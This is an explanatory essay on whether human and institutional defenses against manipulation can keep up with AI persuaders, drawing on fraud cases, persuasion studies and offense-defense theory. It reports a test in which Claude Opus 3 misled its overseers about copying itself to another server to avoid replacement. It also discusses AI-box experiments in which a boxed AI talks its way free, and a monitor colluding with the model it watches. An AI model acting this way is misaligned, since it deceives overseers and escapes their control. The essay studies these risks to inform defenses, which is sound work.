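# Can Defenses Against Manipulation Keep Pace with AI Persuaders?

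## The question and the terms it needs

People and institutions defend themselves against manipulation in many ways. A shopper learns to distrust an offer that ends tonight, an email provider filters out messages that pose as a bank, and a company requires two signatures on a large payment. Nearly all of these defenses developed in response to human manipulators. AI systems can now hold persuasive conversations too, mostly through large language models, which are programs that learn to write and converse from enormous amounts of text. These systems are getting more persuasive. It is an open question whether defenses can improve as quickly, and the answer depends a good deal on the defense.

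Bank payments show why. When a thief uses a stolen card, the bank can notice that the purchase doesn't fit the customer's habits, decline it and block the card. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take without the customer's consent in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body. A bank has much less to go on when a fraudster has talked the customer into paying. In 2018 criminals convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband, who banked with Barclays, to move their money to "safe accounts". In two visits to a branch, the couple told the bank to send a total of £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Before each transfer, the bank phoned Mrs Philipp to ask whether she had made the request and wanted to go ahead, and each time she said yes. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023)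 went against her on the main point, holding that a bank must carry out its customer's clear instruction unless the contract provides otherwise, and need not consider whether the payment is wise.

Banks call the stolen-card case unauthorized fraud, because a thief makes the payment. In authorized fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into making the payment.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

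Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. A dentist who shows a patient an X-ray and recommends a filling is persuading, and so is a con artist. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. An aunt who responds to every holiday plan by saying she may not live to see another summer is manipulating, even if what she says is true.

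Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it doesn't require a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping the staff will expect a wealthy physician.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and manipulation as a subset of persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead treats manipulation and persuasion as overlapping, with persuasion able to work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. So two studies that both report that an AI system is "persuasive" may not be measuring the same thing.

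Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the proposals into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds cases that each one misses. If manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target will almost certainly notice them. Accounts based on trickery leave out emotional blackmail, which can work without any false belief, and accounts based on pressure leave out pure misdirection. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined two of the ideas, proposing that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. His definition covers these cases but doesn't explain what deceit and pressure have in common.

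The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who builds a filter for manipulation has to specify what it should detect. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, lists the disagreement among the obstacles to monitoring AI systems. It adds that measures against manipulation would probably also limit useful applications in education, emotional support and commerce.

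Deception is also harder to define for machines, because it requires an intention and people disagree about whether language models have any. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a test based only on behavior. Under this test, an AI system "believes" a claim if it acts differently when the claim is true than when it is false, and it deceives if it promotes a claim while acting as though the claim were not true. A booking bot that tells every customer that one room is left, then goes on selling rooms, meets the test regardless of what happens inside it.

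Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the manipulative process from its outcome. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs or actions changed afterwards. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change. Counting tactics such as guilt trips in a transcript is therefore a poor way to estimate harm, and a change in someone's opinion does not prove that they were manipulated.

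### Cognitive and structural defenses

A cognitive defense is something in the target's own mind, such as suspicion, knowledge of common tactics or a remembered warning. For example, a pensioner might hang up on a caller after remembering from a leaflet that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account". Structural defenses operate outside the target's mind and include spam filters, login codes, payment delays, second approvers and alert bank clerks. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing firm £16,000 for guttering and returned to their branch because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff, whom the roofers had not pressured, called the police, who arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud.

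The two kinds overlap more than the definitions suggest, because many structural defenses end by asking the target a question. The bank called Mrs Philipp as part of its procedure, but the criminals had already won her over by the time she gave her answer. On-screen payment warnings have the same weakness. A useful test of any defense is whether it would still work if the target were completely convinced. A spam filter would, since the target never sees the message, and giving a colleague a veto probably would too, but a pop-up that asks "Are you sure?" would not.

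### Defenses calibrated on human manipulators

A defense is calibrated on human manipulators if it works well enough because the attacker has human limits. The attacker has limited time and patience, speaks a few languages, knows little about the victim, and can handle only so many targets at once. Much of our ordinary safety depends on these unwritten assumptions.

Romance-baiting scams show the limits in practice. A stranger builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams. Workers there handle dozens of conversations at a time. Because building trust takes so much labor, they drop people who have little money, reply rarely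 or keep voicing doubts. A mildly suspicious person could therefore stay safe just by taking more effort to deceive than other targets.

An AI persuader breaks most of these assumptions, though not all of them equally:

- **Time and patience.** *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI-driven persuasion, notes that AI systems don't tire and can keep a conversation going for as long as the other person will. They can also draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. If an extra week of chat costs next to nothing, there is little reason to drop the doubters.
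- **Languages.** In the 34 interviews that covered AI, every one of Gressel and colleagues' insiders reported daily use of ChatGPT, partly to write to victims in languages such as Arabic, Cantonese and Portuguese. Clumsy grammar stops being a warning sign.
- **Knowledge of the victim.** Workers paste in the chat history and get back a reply that fits it. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email (a message that poses as a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click or pay) that a model wrote from an AI-written profile of its target.
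- **Simultaneous targets.** Some compounds were testing setups in which one worker uses a language model to answer several victims at once.

Human skill may also no longer limit persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants.

The assumption about cost had held up best. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for access to the models, and that the syndicates kept the final stage, where the money changes hands, for their most experienced people. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling prices to change that comparison. *Artificial Influence* lists other handicaps of AI systems: they have no body or firsthand experience, and many people distrust new technology. That distrust helps only if the target knows the correspondent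 is a machine.

Structural defenses can also rely on attackers having human limits. A 24-hour hold on a payment gives the victim a day to think, but it helps less if the persuader keeps talking to them throughout. Requiring a second approver is a strong check against an attacker who struggles to keep one story consistent, but it is weaker against a system that can work on both people at once. By contrast, a cap on daily transfers sets the same limit no matter who the persuader is.

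### Four meanings of "keeping pace"

People who say that defenses are keeping pace, or failing to, can mean at least four things:

1. The success rate per attempt: the share of approaches that work.
2. Total harm: the number of victims, or the money lost.
3. The cost per success: what an attacker spends for each victim.
4. Whether any catastrophic success occurs, meaning one so damaging that good averages don't make up for it.

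These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a gang spends £100,000 a year on approaches by human scammers, at £10 each. One approach in fifty works, and each ordinary victim loses £1,000. The gang then switches to AI, which cuts the price of an approach to 10p, while defenders cut the success rate to one in a thousand. Before the switch, one approach in a million also ended in catastrophe, say because it fooled a treasurer who could move a company's entire reserves. The defenders cut this rate twentyfold too.

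| | Human scammers | AI scammers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary victims | 200 | 1,000 |
| Their total loss | £200,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Attacker's cost per success | £500 | £100 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | about 1% | about 5% |

Each approach is twenty times less likely to work, but everything else has become about five times worse. If an attacker has a budget *B*, each attempt costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the number of successes is *Bp*/*c* and the cost per success is *c*/*p*. The cost of an attempt fell a hundredfold and the success rate only twentyfold, so successes rose fivefold. To hold total harm steady against a fixed budget, defenders have to cut the success rate by the same factor as attackers cut the cost of an attempt. The last row assumes that attempts are independent, so the chance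 of at least one catastrophe in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, where *q* is the chance that a single attempt ends in catastrophe.

The gang in the example would have trouble finding a million people to approach, but real measures can also move in opposite directions. In 2025, British cases of unauthorized fraud rose 11% while the money lost fell 5%. The figure of 70p in every £1 is closest to the first meaning, and it isn't enough by itself to answer the question under any of the others.

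### The two main positions

On one view, AI persuaders will outpace human defenses because minds and institutions change slowly, while the persuaders improve with every new model and every conversation they learn from. *Artificial Influence* considers four remedies (banning persuasive AI, making AI systems identify themselves, building truthful AI, and legal liability and regulation) and concludes that none would be "airtight". The larger risk it describes is that most persuasive power could pass to machines, and people could lose some control over their own future as a result.

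The opposing position is that defenses can improve about as fast as AI persuaders. AI can help defenders too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for instance, presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models. Institutions can add checks that don't depend on one another, and the public can learn. People who hold this view think the public is already learning, and they cite British losses to scammers posing as banks or the police, which in 2025 were the lowest since comparable records began in 2020. Bengio and colleagues don't take this side, and they call the evidence for every proposed remedy mixed, but they give reasons why manipulation may be harder in real life than in the laboratory. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and people face real consequences for being wrong and hear competing views.

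### Human misuse and misaligned AI

The question matters for two kinds of persuader. One is a person who uses AI to get money or passwords out of people, or to spread extremist views. The other is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might need people to approve a request, share a login, do physical work or keep quiet about something they have noticed. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a transcript of a test in which researchers told a model, Claude Opus 3, to defend its goal at all costs, then let it find messages suggesting that it would be shut down and replaced. When someone in the role of management asked how a copy of it had ended up on another server, the model reasoned that it should be vague and redirect their attention, then replied that it wasn't sure how that could have happened. Because the researchers had told the model to defend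 its goal, the transcript is evidence that a model can deceive its overseers, but little evidence of how often one would.

Some defenses work against both. A second approver can stop a fraudulent invoice, and can also stop an engineer whom an AI system has persuaded to switch off a safeguard. But a fraud gang needs a steady supply of victims and has to collect its money through accounts that banks can freeze. A misaligned AI might need only one helper with the right access, and there may be no payment to block. A low success rate is much less reassuring in that case, because a single success could be catastrophic.

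## Arguments that AI persuaders will outrun human defenses, and the replies

The worry that an AI could talk one well-placed person into helping it is much older than ChatGPT. It belongs to a broader argument that AI persuaders will outrun human defenses, which goes roughly like this:

1. Even the most persuasive humans fall well short of the limit of what persuasion can do.
2. AI can go beyond them, because it works faster, forgets less, can use personal data and can learn from millions of conversations.
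3. Human minds change slowly.
4. So the gap between AI persuasion and human resistance will widen.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people rely mainly on their own minds to resist manipulation. The argument is much weaker against structural defenses such as transfer caps.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought developers could make such an AI safe by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. He thought the AI would talk someone into releasing it. Some of his opponents couldn't imagine anything an AI might type that would change their minds, so he offered to test them. He would play the AI in a private chat, and the other person would play the gatekeeper with the power to let it out. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper still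 refused, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

He ran the test twice that year, the second time for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out. Outsiders don't know how he did it, because both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret. After people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. Another enthusiast, Justin Corwin, ran 26 trials with no time limit. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* records that the two men won many of their games, but not all.

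Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right, because there were few games and nobody can check what happened in them. The results do count against the belief that firmly deciding to say no is enough protection. But the persuader in every game was human, so we can learn very little from them about whether greater than human persuasive skill is possible.

The rules also took away most of the defenses that a real laboratory would have. Under the protocol that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, the gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up, can't consult friends and has sole authority over the release. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. This sensibly tests whether one person can hold out by resolve alone, but it is a poor guide to how an organization would fare. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in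 which the AI must convince all or most of a committee, but said he didn't have time to run anything so complicated.

### Forecasts since 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in a social media post on October 25, 2023. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, in which he said, without giving reasons, that he expected AI to surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

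*Artificial Influence*, by Burtell and Woodside, gives several reasons AI systems could be more persuasive than people. An AI system never tires and has no reputation to protect. It can play a role that invites trust, such as a therapist's, and use what it learned from other patients to adjust how it talks to each one. The paper also considers what would happen if such systems became more persuasive than 99% of humans. People's beliefs might then follow those of the machines, or of the small group running them.

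By October 2025 Altman was more worried about persuasion that nobody intends. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he imagined most of the world talking to a single model that keeps learning from those conversations until it "subtly convinces you of something". There was a small precedent in 2022, when Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He came away convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never intended. Altman's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less concerned, and said that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade".

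In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026) reported that AI had beaten skilled, well-paid human persuaders. Jack Clark (2026) called the results "definitive" in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer. Still, the finding removes the simplest objection to the argument, that machines can't match skilled people. The remaining objections are about how much more persuasive AI can become and whether people outside an experiment will listen to it.

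### Whether the listener sets a ceiling

Persuasion is limited by what the listener is able and willing to take in. The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* makes a comparison with chess, where a program far stronger than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. An AI restricted to a few hundred words of text may be similarly limited. The post suggests that AI is unlikely to be much more persuasive than a charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each follower or be in a great many places at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also cites influential communication theories according to which human persuadability has hard psychological limits.

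Some researchers have found what appears to be a limit on how persuasive a single message can be. An article from Bocconi University describes a study in which small AI models already matched humans at writing such messages, and it suggests that knowing the limit helps society prepare. But it also notes that the researchers hadn't tuned the messages for persuasion, and that conversation or tailoring might change the limit. In a conversation, a persuader can learn the other person's doubts and respond to them.

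People who think superhuman persuasion is possible reply that the best persuasion so far is a poor guide to the best possible. An ancient Athenian who assumed that the coldest winter in living memory had reached the lowest possible temperature would have been wrong by several hundred degrees. Anyone who claims to know the limit of persuasion therefore has the burden of proof, although the analogy doesn't show that the limit is far away.

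A better reply accepts that there is a ceiling on how far each listener can be persuaded. A preacher, a car salesman and a patient friend succeed with different people. A system that could imitate all three and choose the right one for each listener would outperform each of them, even if it did nothing to any listener that some human couldn't have done. The ceiling may also be too high to offer much comfort. Another forum post, *Slightly super persuasion will do*, makes this point in its title, and the Bocconi article gives the example of a five-point shift, which can decide an election when repeated across millions of voters.

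How much more persuasive AI can become probably depends on why persuasion is hard. The economist Zachary Wojtowicz, in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats this as a question of computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work it takes to solve a problem. If the hard part is finding the right argument among a huge number of possible ones, faster machines should keep getting better at persuasion, but more searching won't help much if the hard part is that the listener doesn't want to be convinced.

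### Learning to persuade, and getting a hearing

AI improves fastest at tasks that developers can score easily, such as math problems with known answers. Persuasion is harder to score because people seldom announce that they have changed their minds, and they may change back within a week. Records of old conversations can teach a model to predict what people will say, but that isn't the same as knowing which reply would have changed what they said. Training on millions of conversations may therefore help less than it seems.

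Some persuaders do have a clear measure of success, though. A seller knows whether the customer bought, and a scammer knows whether the victim paid. Ordinary chatbots are also trained partly on human approval. Andrew Maynard's *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) cites research in which human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training a model to please people doesn't by itself teach it to change their minds, but it does teach it a good way to gain their trust.

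Reach is a more serious obstacle. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, before the large experiments of 2025 and 2026. He said that a propagandist can already get an article written for a few thousand dollars, and that the expensive part is getting people to read it. He guessed that one in a hundred people who click on it will reach the end, and said that another thousand articles on the same subject would make no difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* raises a similar doubt about its own results. The most effective conversations were long and full of information, and it isn't clear that many people would sit through one outside a survey.

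This is a good objection to the idea of AI flooding the internet with propaganda, but it is weaker against a service that people already open every day. *Artificial Influence* describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to a study by its makers, a session with Xiaoice averaged 23 conversational turns, against nine in text conversations between humans. The paper gives the hypothetical example of such a companion asking its user what they thought of last night's political debate, then gently casting doubt on one of the candidates. Scammers also don't need a mass audience, since they only need one person at a time to reply.

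Mercier's account of what changes minds also gives AI more of an opening than he allowed. He thinks people change their views through repeated discussion with someone they have no reason to distrust, who can answer their objections and share experiences. He mentioned an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home about transgender rights for 20 minutes and had a small but measurable effect. He also said that a philosopher like Peter Singer would convince far more readers if he could respond to each of them. At the time, he found it hard to see how anyone could do this on a large scale, and he said that language models weren't his field. Language models can hold a separate conversation with each person at that scale, but they can't as easily supply the standing of a friend or colleague, or the listener's free time.

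### Mercier's case that people are vigilant

These points rest on a broader claim that people are good at deciding whom to trust. Mercier (2020) defends this claim in *Not Born Yesterday* and argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. He calls the underlying abilities "open vigilance". People check what others tell them against what they already know and what they know of the speaker, which lets them listen without being easily misled.

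Mercier also uses evolution to argue against the prediction of a widening gap. He thinks better manipulation would make people stop listening rather than leave them helpless. If listeners lost out on average by listening, evolution would have led them to stop. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans take in far more information from each other than any other great ape does, and Mercier argues that they could only come to do so because they can tell good information from bad. He therefore thinks the common picture of an arms race, in which humans began gullible and grew more skeptical as liars improved, is wrong about the starting point.

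A reviewer at the anthropology site Traditions of Conflict agrees with the book that writers have greatly exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Even if most people can ignore most lies, a few lies can still do great damage, and a scammer can make a living from the few that succeed.

Maynard objects that human vigilance evolved and was trained on other humans. We judge a speaker partly by how fluently they explain something, how closely they attend to our situation and whether they stand to gain. These signs are informative in people because they take effort or are hard to fake. A language model produces fluent, attentive text with almost no effort, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals". The system really has them, so there is no pretense to detect, but they don't mean what they would in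 a human. He adds that people look for reasons to doubt a claim and accept it when they find none, and a helpful assistant has no visible stake, such as a salesman's commission, to prompt doubt.

Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. He expects ordinary defenses to keep working when the decision is plainly important, or when the user has been warned that the system may mislead them, knows the subject well, compares several sources, or has seen the system make mistakes. His analysis covers AI that developers meant to be helpful, not deliberate manipulation. That matters for fraud, because a scammer's chatbot eventually has to ask for money, which can alert a suspicious person. An assistant that slants its advice slightly may never make such a revealing request.

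Mercier's evidence is mostly about public campaigns aimed at people who don't care much and can't reply, while Maynard is concerned with a private conversation that the user started because they wanted help. Both could be right, in which case the record of failed propaganda is less reassuring about chatbots than about fake news.

### Refusing to engage

A person can also end the conversation, which the AI-box rules forbid. This is probably the easiest defense, since even a brilliant argument has no effect on someone who never hears it.

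Refusing to engage requires the person to recognize what is happening. Maynard suggests that people may not see a conversation with an AI assistant as a persuasion attempt, since they went to it for help. A label would tell them that they are talking to a machine, but *Artificial Influence* points out that people can know this and still be persuaded. Some people also can't refuse. An engineer whose job is to check an AI system's work has to read what it writes, and people who use an AI as an adviser can't benefit from its advice if they ignore it.

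The larger drawback of wholesale distrust is that it blocks true information too. Someone who ignores every unexpected call avoids phone scams but also misses the hospital's call about a test result. Mercier thinks the rejection of true information is already the bigger problem. People who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have nearly always heard the correct account somewhere, he says, and rejected it. A manipulator may even want people to distrust accurate sources. Mercier gives the example of Germany in the Second World War, which tried to discredit the BBC when it could no longer get its own people to believe its propaganda.

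Mercier answers that people don't judge each claim in isolation. They rely on newspapers, colleagues and other sources with a record of being right, and a lot of rubbish elsewhere doesn't change that record. He accepts that everything would stop working if those sources became unreliable. So selective trust can avoid most of the harm of general distrust, but much of the defense against manipulation then depends on institutions rather than individuals.

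### The case that defenses can keep up

People who expect defenses to keep up can grant that a lone person who talks for hours with a very good persuader will often be manipulated. They argue that the individual is only part of the defense and also changes over time.

One reply is that the public learns to resist persuasion. Human brains change over evolutionary time, but Maynard notes that much of our skepticism is cultural and can change much faster. Over the 20th century, people learned to discount advertising. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) offers some evidence that these lessons carry over to AI. Participants generally preferred ads written by AI to ads written by humans, but this advantage disappeared when the ads claimed that supplies were running out. The paper's explanation is that shoppers recognize this tactic and become wary. That is plausible, but the result shows only that the AI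 did no better than human copywriters, and the tactic might still have worked for both.

The worry is that people may not learn to resist AI persuaders fast enough, or may find no stable pattern to learn. People learned to distrust "last few remaining" because they saw the phrase repeatedly and found that it was often untrue. Many AI errors go unnoticed, so people don't learn from them, and a persuader that adapts to each person may never repeat a recognizable phrase. Lessons learned in one setting can also fail in another. *Artificial Influence* observes that American regulators don't police boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers see through them in an ad. The same customers might believe the boast from an assistant they trusted.

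Defenders can use AI too. *Artificial Influence* describes a system that would read along with the user and point out deceptive language written by another AI. Mercier puts fake news at no more than 2% or 3% of the information on social networks, so he argues that if AI makes all writing more engaging, reliable news will gain far more than fake news. This argument doesn't apply to a private chat with a scammer, where nothing honest competes with the scammer's messages unless the victim is running an AI of their own. And a user who lets an assistant decide what to believe is still vulnerable, because anyone who can influence the assistant can influence the user.

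Finally, institutions don't depend on one person's judgment. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper had sole power to release the AI, and few organizations would knowingly give one person that much authority over something so dangerous. If several people must approve a decision, the persuader has to convince all of them, and they can compare notes. This helps only to the extent that their judgments are independent. If every member of a committee asks the same AI model for advice, one bias in that model could sway them all, and the extra approvers would add very little protection.

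### Using AI to find and fix human weaknesses

AI safety researchers have discussed a more ambitious defense on their online forums. The idea is to have AI find the weak points in human judgment first, so that people can protect themselves before anyone exploits them. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers train one AI system to convince paid participants of various claims, some true and some false.
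2. A second system studies which techniques worked for the false claims and describes them in terms that a person can understand and check. One technique might be to use the word "important" in two slightly different senses, so that the conclusion doesn't follow.
3. A third system learns to spot these techniques and warns the participants when one appears.
4. The first system then has to find new techniques that get past the warnings, and the cycle repeats.

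The developers never release the persuader to the public. They use the results to train people, build detectors, and teach their other AI systems not to use the techniques.

If it worked, this could also reduce the harm from general distrust. Some ways of arguing, such as pointing to evidence the listener can check, work much better for true claims than for false ones. Once the detector can recognize them, honest persuaders have a strong reason to use them, and dishonest ones can't easily do the same. People could then get better at rejecting false claims while staying as open to true ones.

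The scheme needs claims whose truth the developers already know, so it may not carry over to philosophy or to political questions about values. Some techniques may work only in one setting, and the detector will miss those. A detector capable enough to catch the subtlest tricks might also have goals of its own and cooperate with the system it is supposed to watch.

Critics on the same forums object that the research would also arm attackers, by producing a list of techniques that work on people and a system trained to use them. They compare it to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Researchers who look for security flaws in software face a similar problem, but a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, and no one can do that with minds. The techniques will keep working on anyone who hasn't had the training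 or installed the detector. Other AI systems might also learn them from the published results.

The main reply is that scalable deception is so useful that someone will probably develop these techniques anyway, so defenders are better off knowing about them. This is convincing for tricks that criminals already use or will soon discover, but much less so for a technique that only a large, deliberate search would have found. Developers could release the detector and keep the list of techniques secret, but attackers could then test messages on the detector until one got through.

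### Disagreements about facts and about words

Many of these disputes are factual, and better evidence could settle them. Researchers can measure how much more persuasive AI is than the best human persuaders, and whether the lead grows with newer models. They can find out how many people will hold a long conversation with a persuasive AI without being paid, and how quickly users learn to discount a misleading one. They should also be able to test whether a detector trained on one generation of persuaders still works against the next.

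Some of the disagreement is about what "superhuman persuasion" means, and more data won't settle it. The term can mean outperforming a typical person, outperforming the best human experts, or being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments support a claim about outperforming experts, but they are far from showing that AI can convince almost anyone. Altman's 2023 forecast looks prescient or premature depending on which meaning he intended, and his post didn't specify.

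People also disagree about what counts as persuasion. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another forum post, concludes that the most effective method is a credible bribe or blackmail threat. If bribery and blackmail count, a limit on how far arguments can move people offers little protection, because a threat can change what someone does without changing their opinions. The AI-box rules draw an unusual line, allowing the player to promise the gatekeeper anything inside the story but not to offer real money. Altman's accidental persuasion is hard to classify for the opposite reason, because nobody is trying to persuade. *Artificial Influence* includes it by defining persuasion as a change in the user's beliefs, but a definition that requires an attempt would exclude it.

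The word "defense" causes a similar problem, because the goal could be just to avoid manipulation or also to know what is going on. Mercier predicts that people will shut down rather than be fooled. If they stop trusting every source, they will meet the first goal but not the second.

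## How the offense-defense balance changes as both sides invest more

AI can make persuaders and defenders better at the same time, but the two improvements won't necessarily cancel out. Scholars of war have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s in what they call offense-defense theory. Its central concept, the offense-defense balance, describes how much attackers achieve with a given investment, relative to what defenders invest. The theory began with armies and borders, so applying it to persuasion takes some guesswork.

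### From armies to a formula

The political scientist Robert Jervis laid out the idea of an offense-defense balance in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), arguing that when attacking is easier than defending, countries have more reason to fear each other and to strike first. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the balance as the ratio of attacker to defender spending at which the attacker wins. If a country has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1.

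Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, noticed a hidden assumption here: if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. This can fail if the defender is building a wall. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German invasion plan took advantage of the gap. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have done much better.

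Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the balance depend on how much the two sides invest. They start from a contest success function, a formula that gives an attack's expected success from both investments:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and E[*S*] is the attacker's expected success. Success might mean territory captured, money stolen, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Investment can mean money or capability, such as the number of tanks. If it means capability, an AI tool that doubles what both sides can do counts as doubling both investments, even if neither side spends more money.

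There are two ways to get a balance out of this function. Ratio-for-success starts from a result the attacker wants, *s*, and divides the defender's investment by the least the attacker must invest to expect that result:

ratio-for-success = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*}

A higher number means an easier attack. (Lynn-Jones put the attacker's spending on top, so his 3:1 becomes one third.) Success-from-a-ratio instead fixes the defender's investment at *r* times the attacker's and asks how well the attacker does:

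success-from-a-ratio = *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*)

When *r* is 1, both sides invest the same amount. If these numbers rise as *D* grows, extra investment by both sides favors attackers, and if they fall, it favors defenders.

### A worked example with software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the hunt for flaws in software. Attackers want flaws that the defenders don't know about, because defenders fix the ones they find. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the two sides' discoveries are random and unrelated, and no new flaws appear in the meantime. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to use is then

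E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, which can't be more than *N*. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defenders miss | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
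| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Both sides put in equal effort in every row, but as that effort grows, the attacker first does better, then worse, and ends up with nothing. This pattern is called offensive-then-defensive scaling. Ratio-for-success shows it too, since the effort the attacker needs relative to the defender's first falls and then rises. When the defender puts in 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, the attacker needs 1.25, 2 and 5 units respectively to expect one usable flaw. If the defender puts in more than 9 units, no amount of effort by the attacker is enough.

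At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can still exploit most of the flaws it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. As both sides invest more, they reach defensive saturation, where the defenders have found all the flaws and the attacker has no gaps left to exploit.

The result is better for defenders if both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they search with similar tools. Each flaw the defender fixes is then more likely to be one the attacker would have used. Both sides could plausibly have similar tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that programs for finding software vulnerabilities can help criminals as well as defenders, so it may be hard to raise *D* without also raising *A*.

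### Whether manipulation follows the same pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't apply their model to manipulation, and mention phishing only as a subject for future work. But they do list four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, and we can ask whether each is plausible for manipulation:

- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker can succeed at one or more points because the defender has covered them too thinly.
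- Local defense superiority: attacks almost never succeed at a point that the defender has fully covered.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

Manipulators can exploit gaps in people's defenses. For example, a scammer who finds a story the public hasn't heard can be very successful with it for a while.

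Local defense superiority is much more doubtful for cognitive defenses. A software attack stops working once developers have properly fixed the flaw it exploits, but someone who has learned about a trick can still fall for it when they are tired or frightened, or when the details happen to fit their situation. Barclays called Mrs Philipp at the right moment, but the calls made no difference. Structural defenses such as transfer caps come closer to local defense superiority.

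Defensive saturation depends on whether human weaknesses are finite, which depends on how we count them. There are fairly few broad weaknesses, such as fear, greed, loneliness, respect for authority, and reluctance to seem rude, but the stories that exploit them are practically unlimited. Defenders might eventually cover the broad weaknesses if learning about the "safe account" story also protects people against a fake tax demand, but they will never finish if people have to learn about each story separately.

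Even then, nobody can patch a weakness for everyone at once, and the patches don't last. People forget what they learned, and every year a new group of young adults opens bank accounts. New weaknesses also appear, contrary to the model's assumption. A new payment app gives scammers new pretexts, and a man who would have ignored a flirtatious stranger last year may respond to one after his wife dies.

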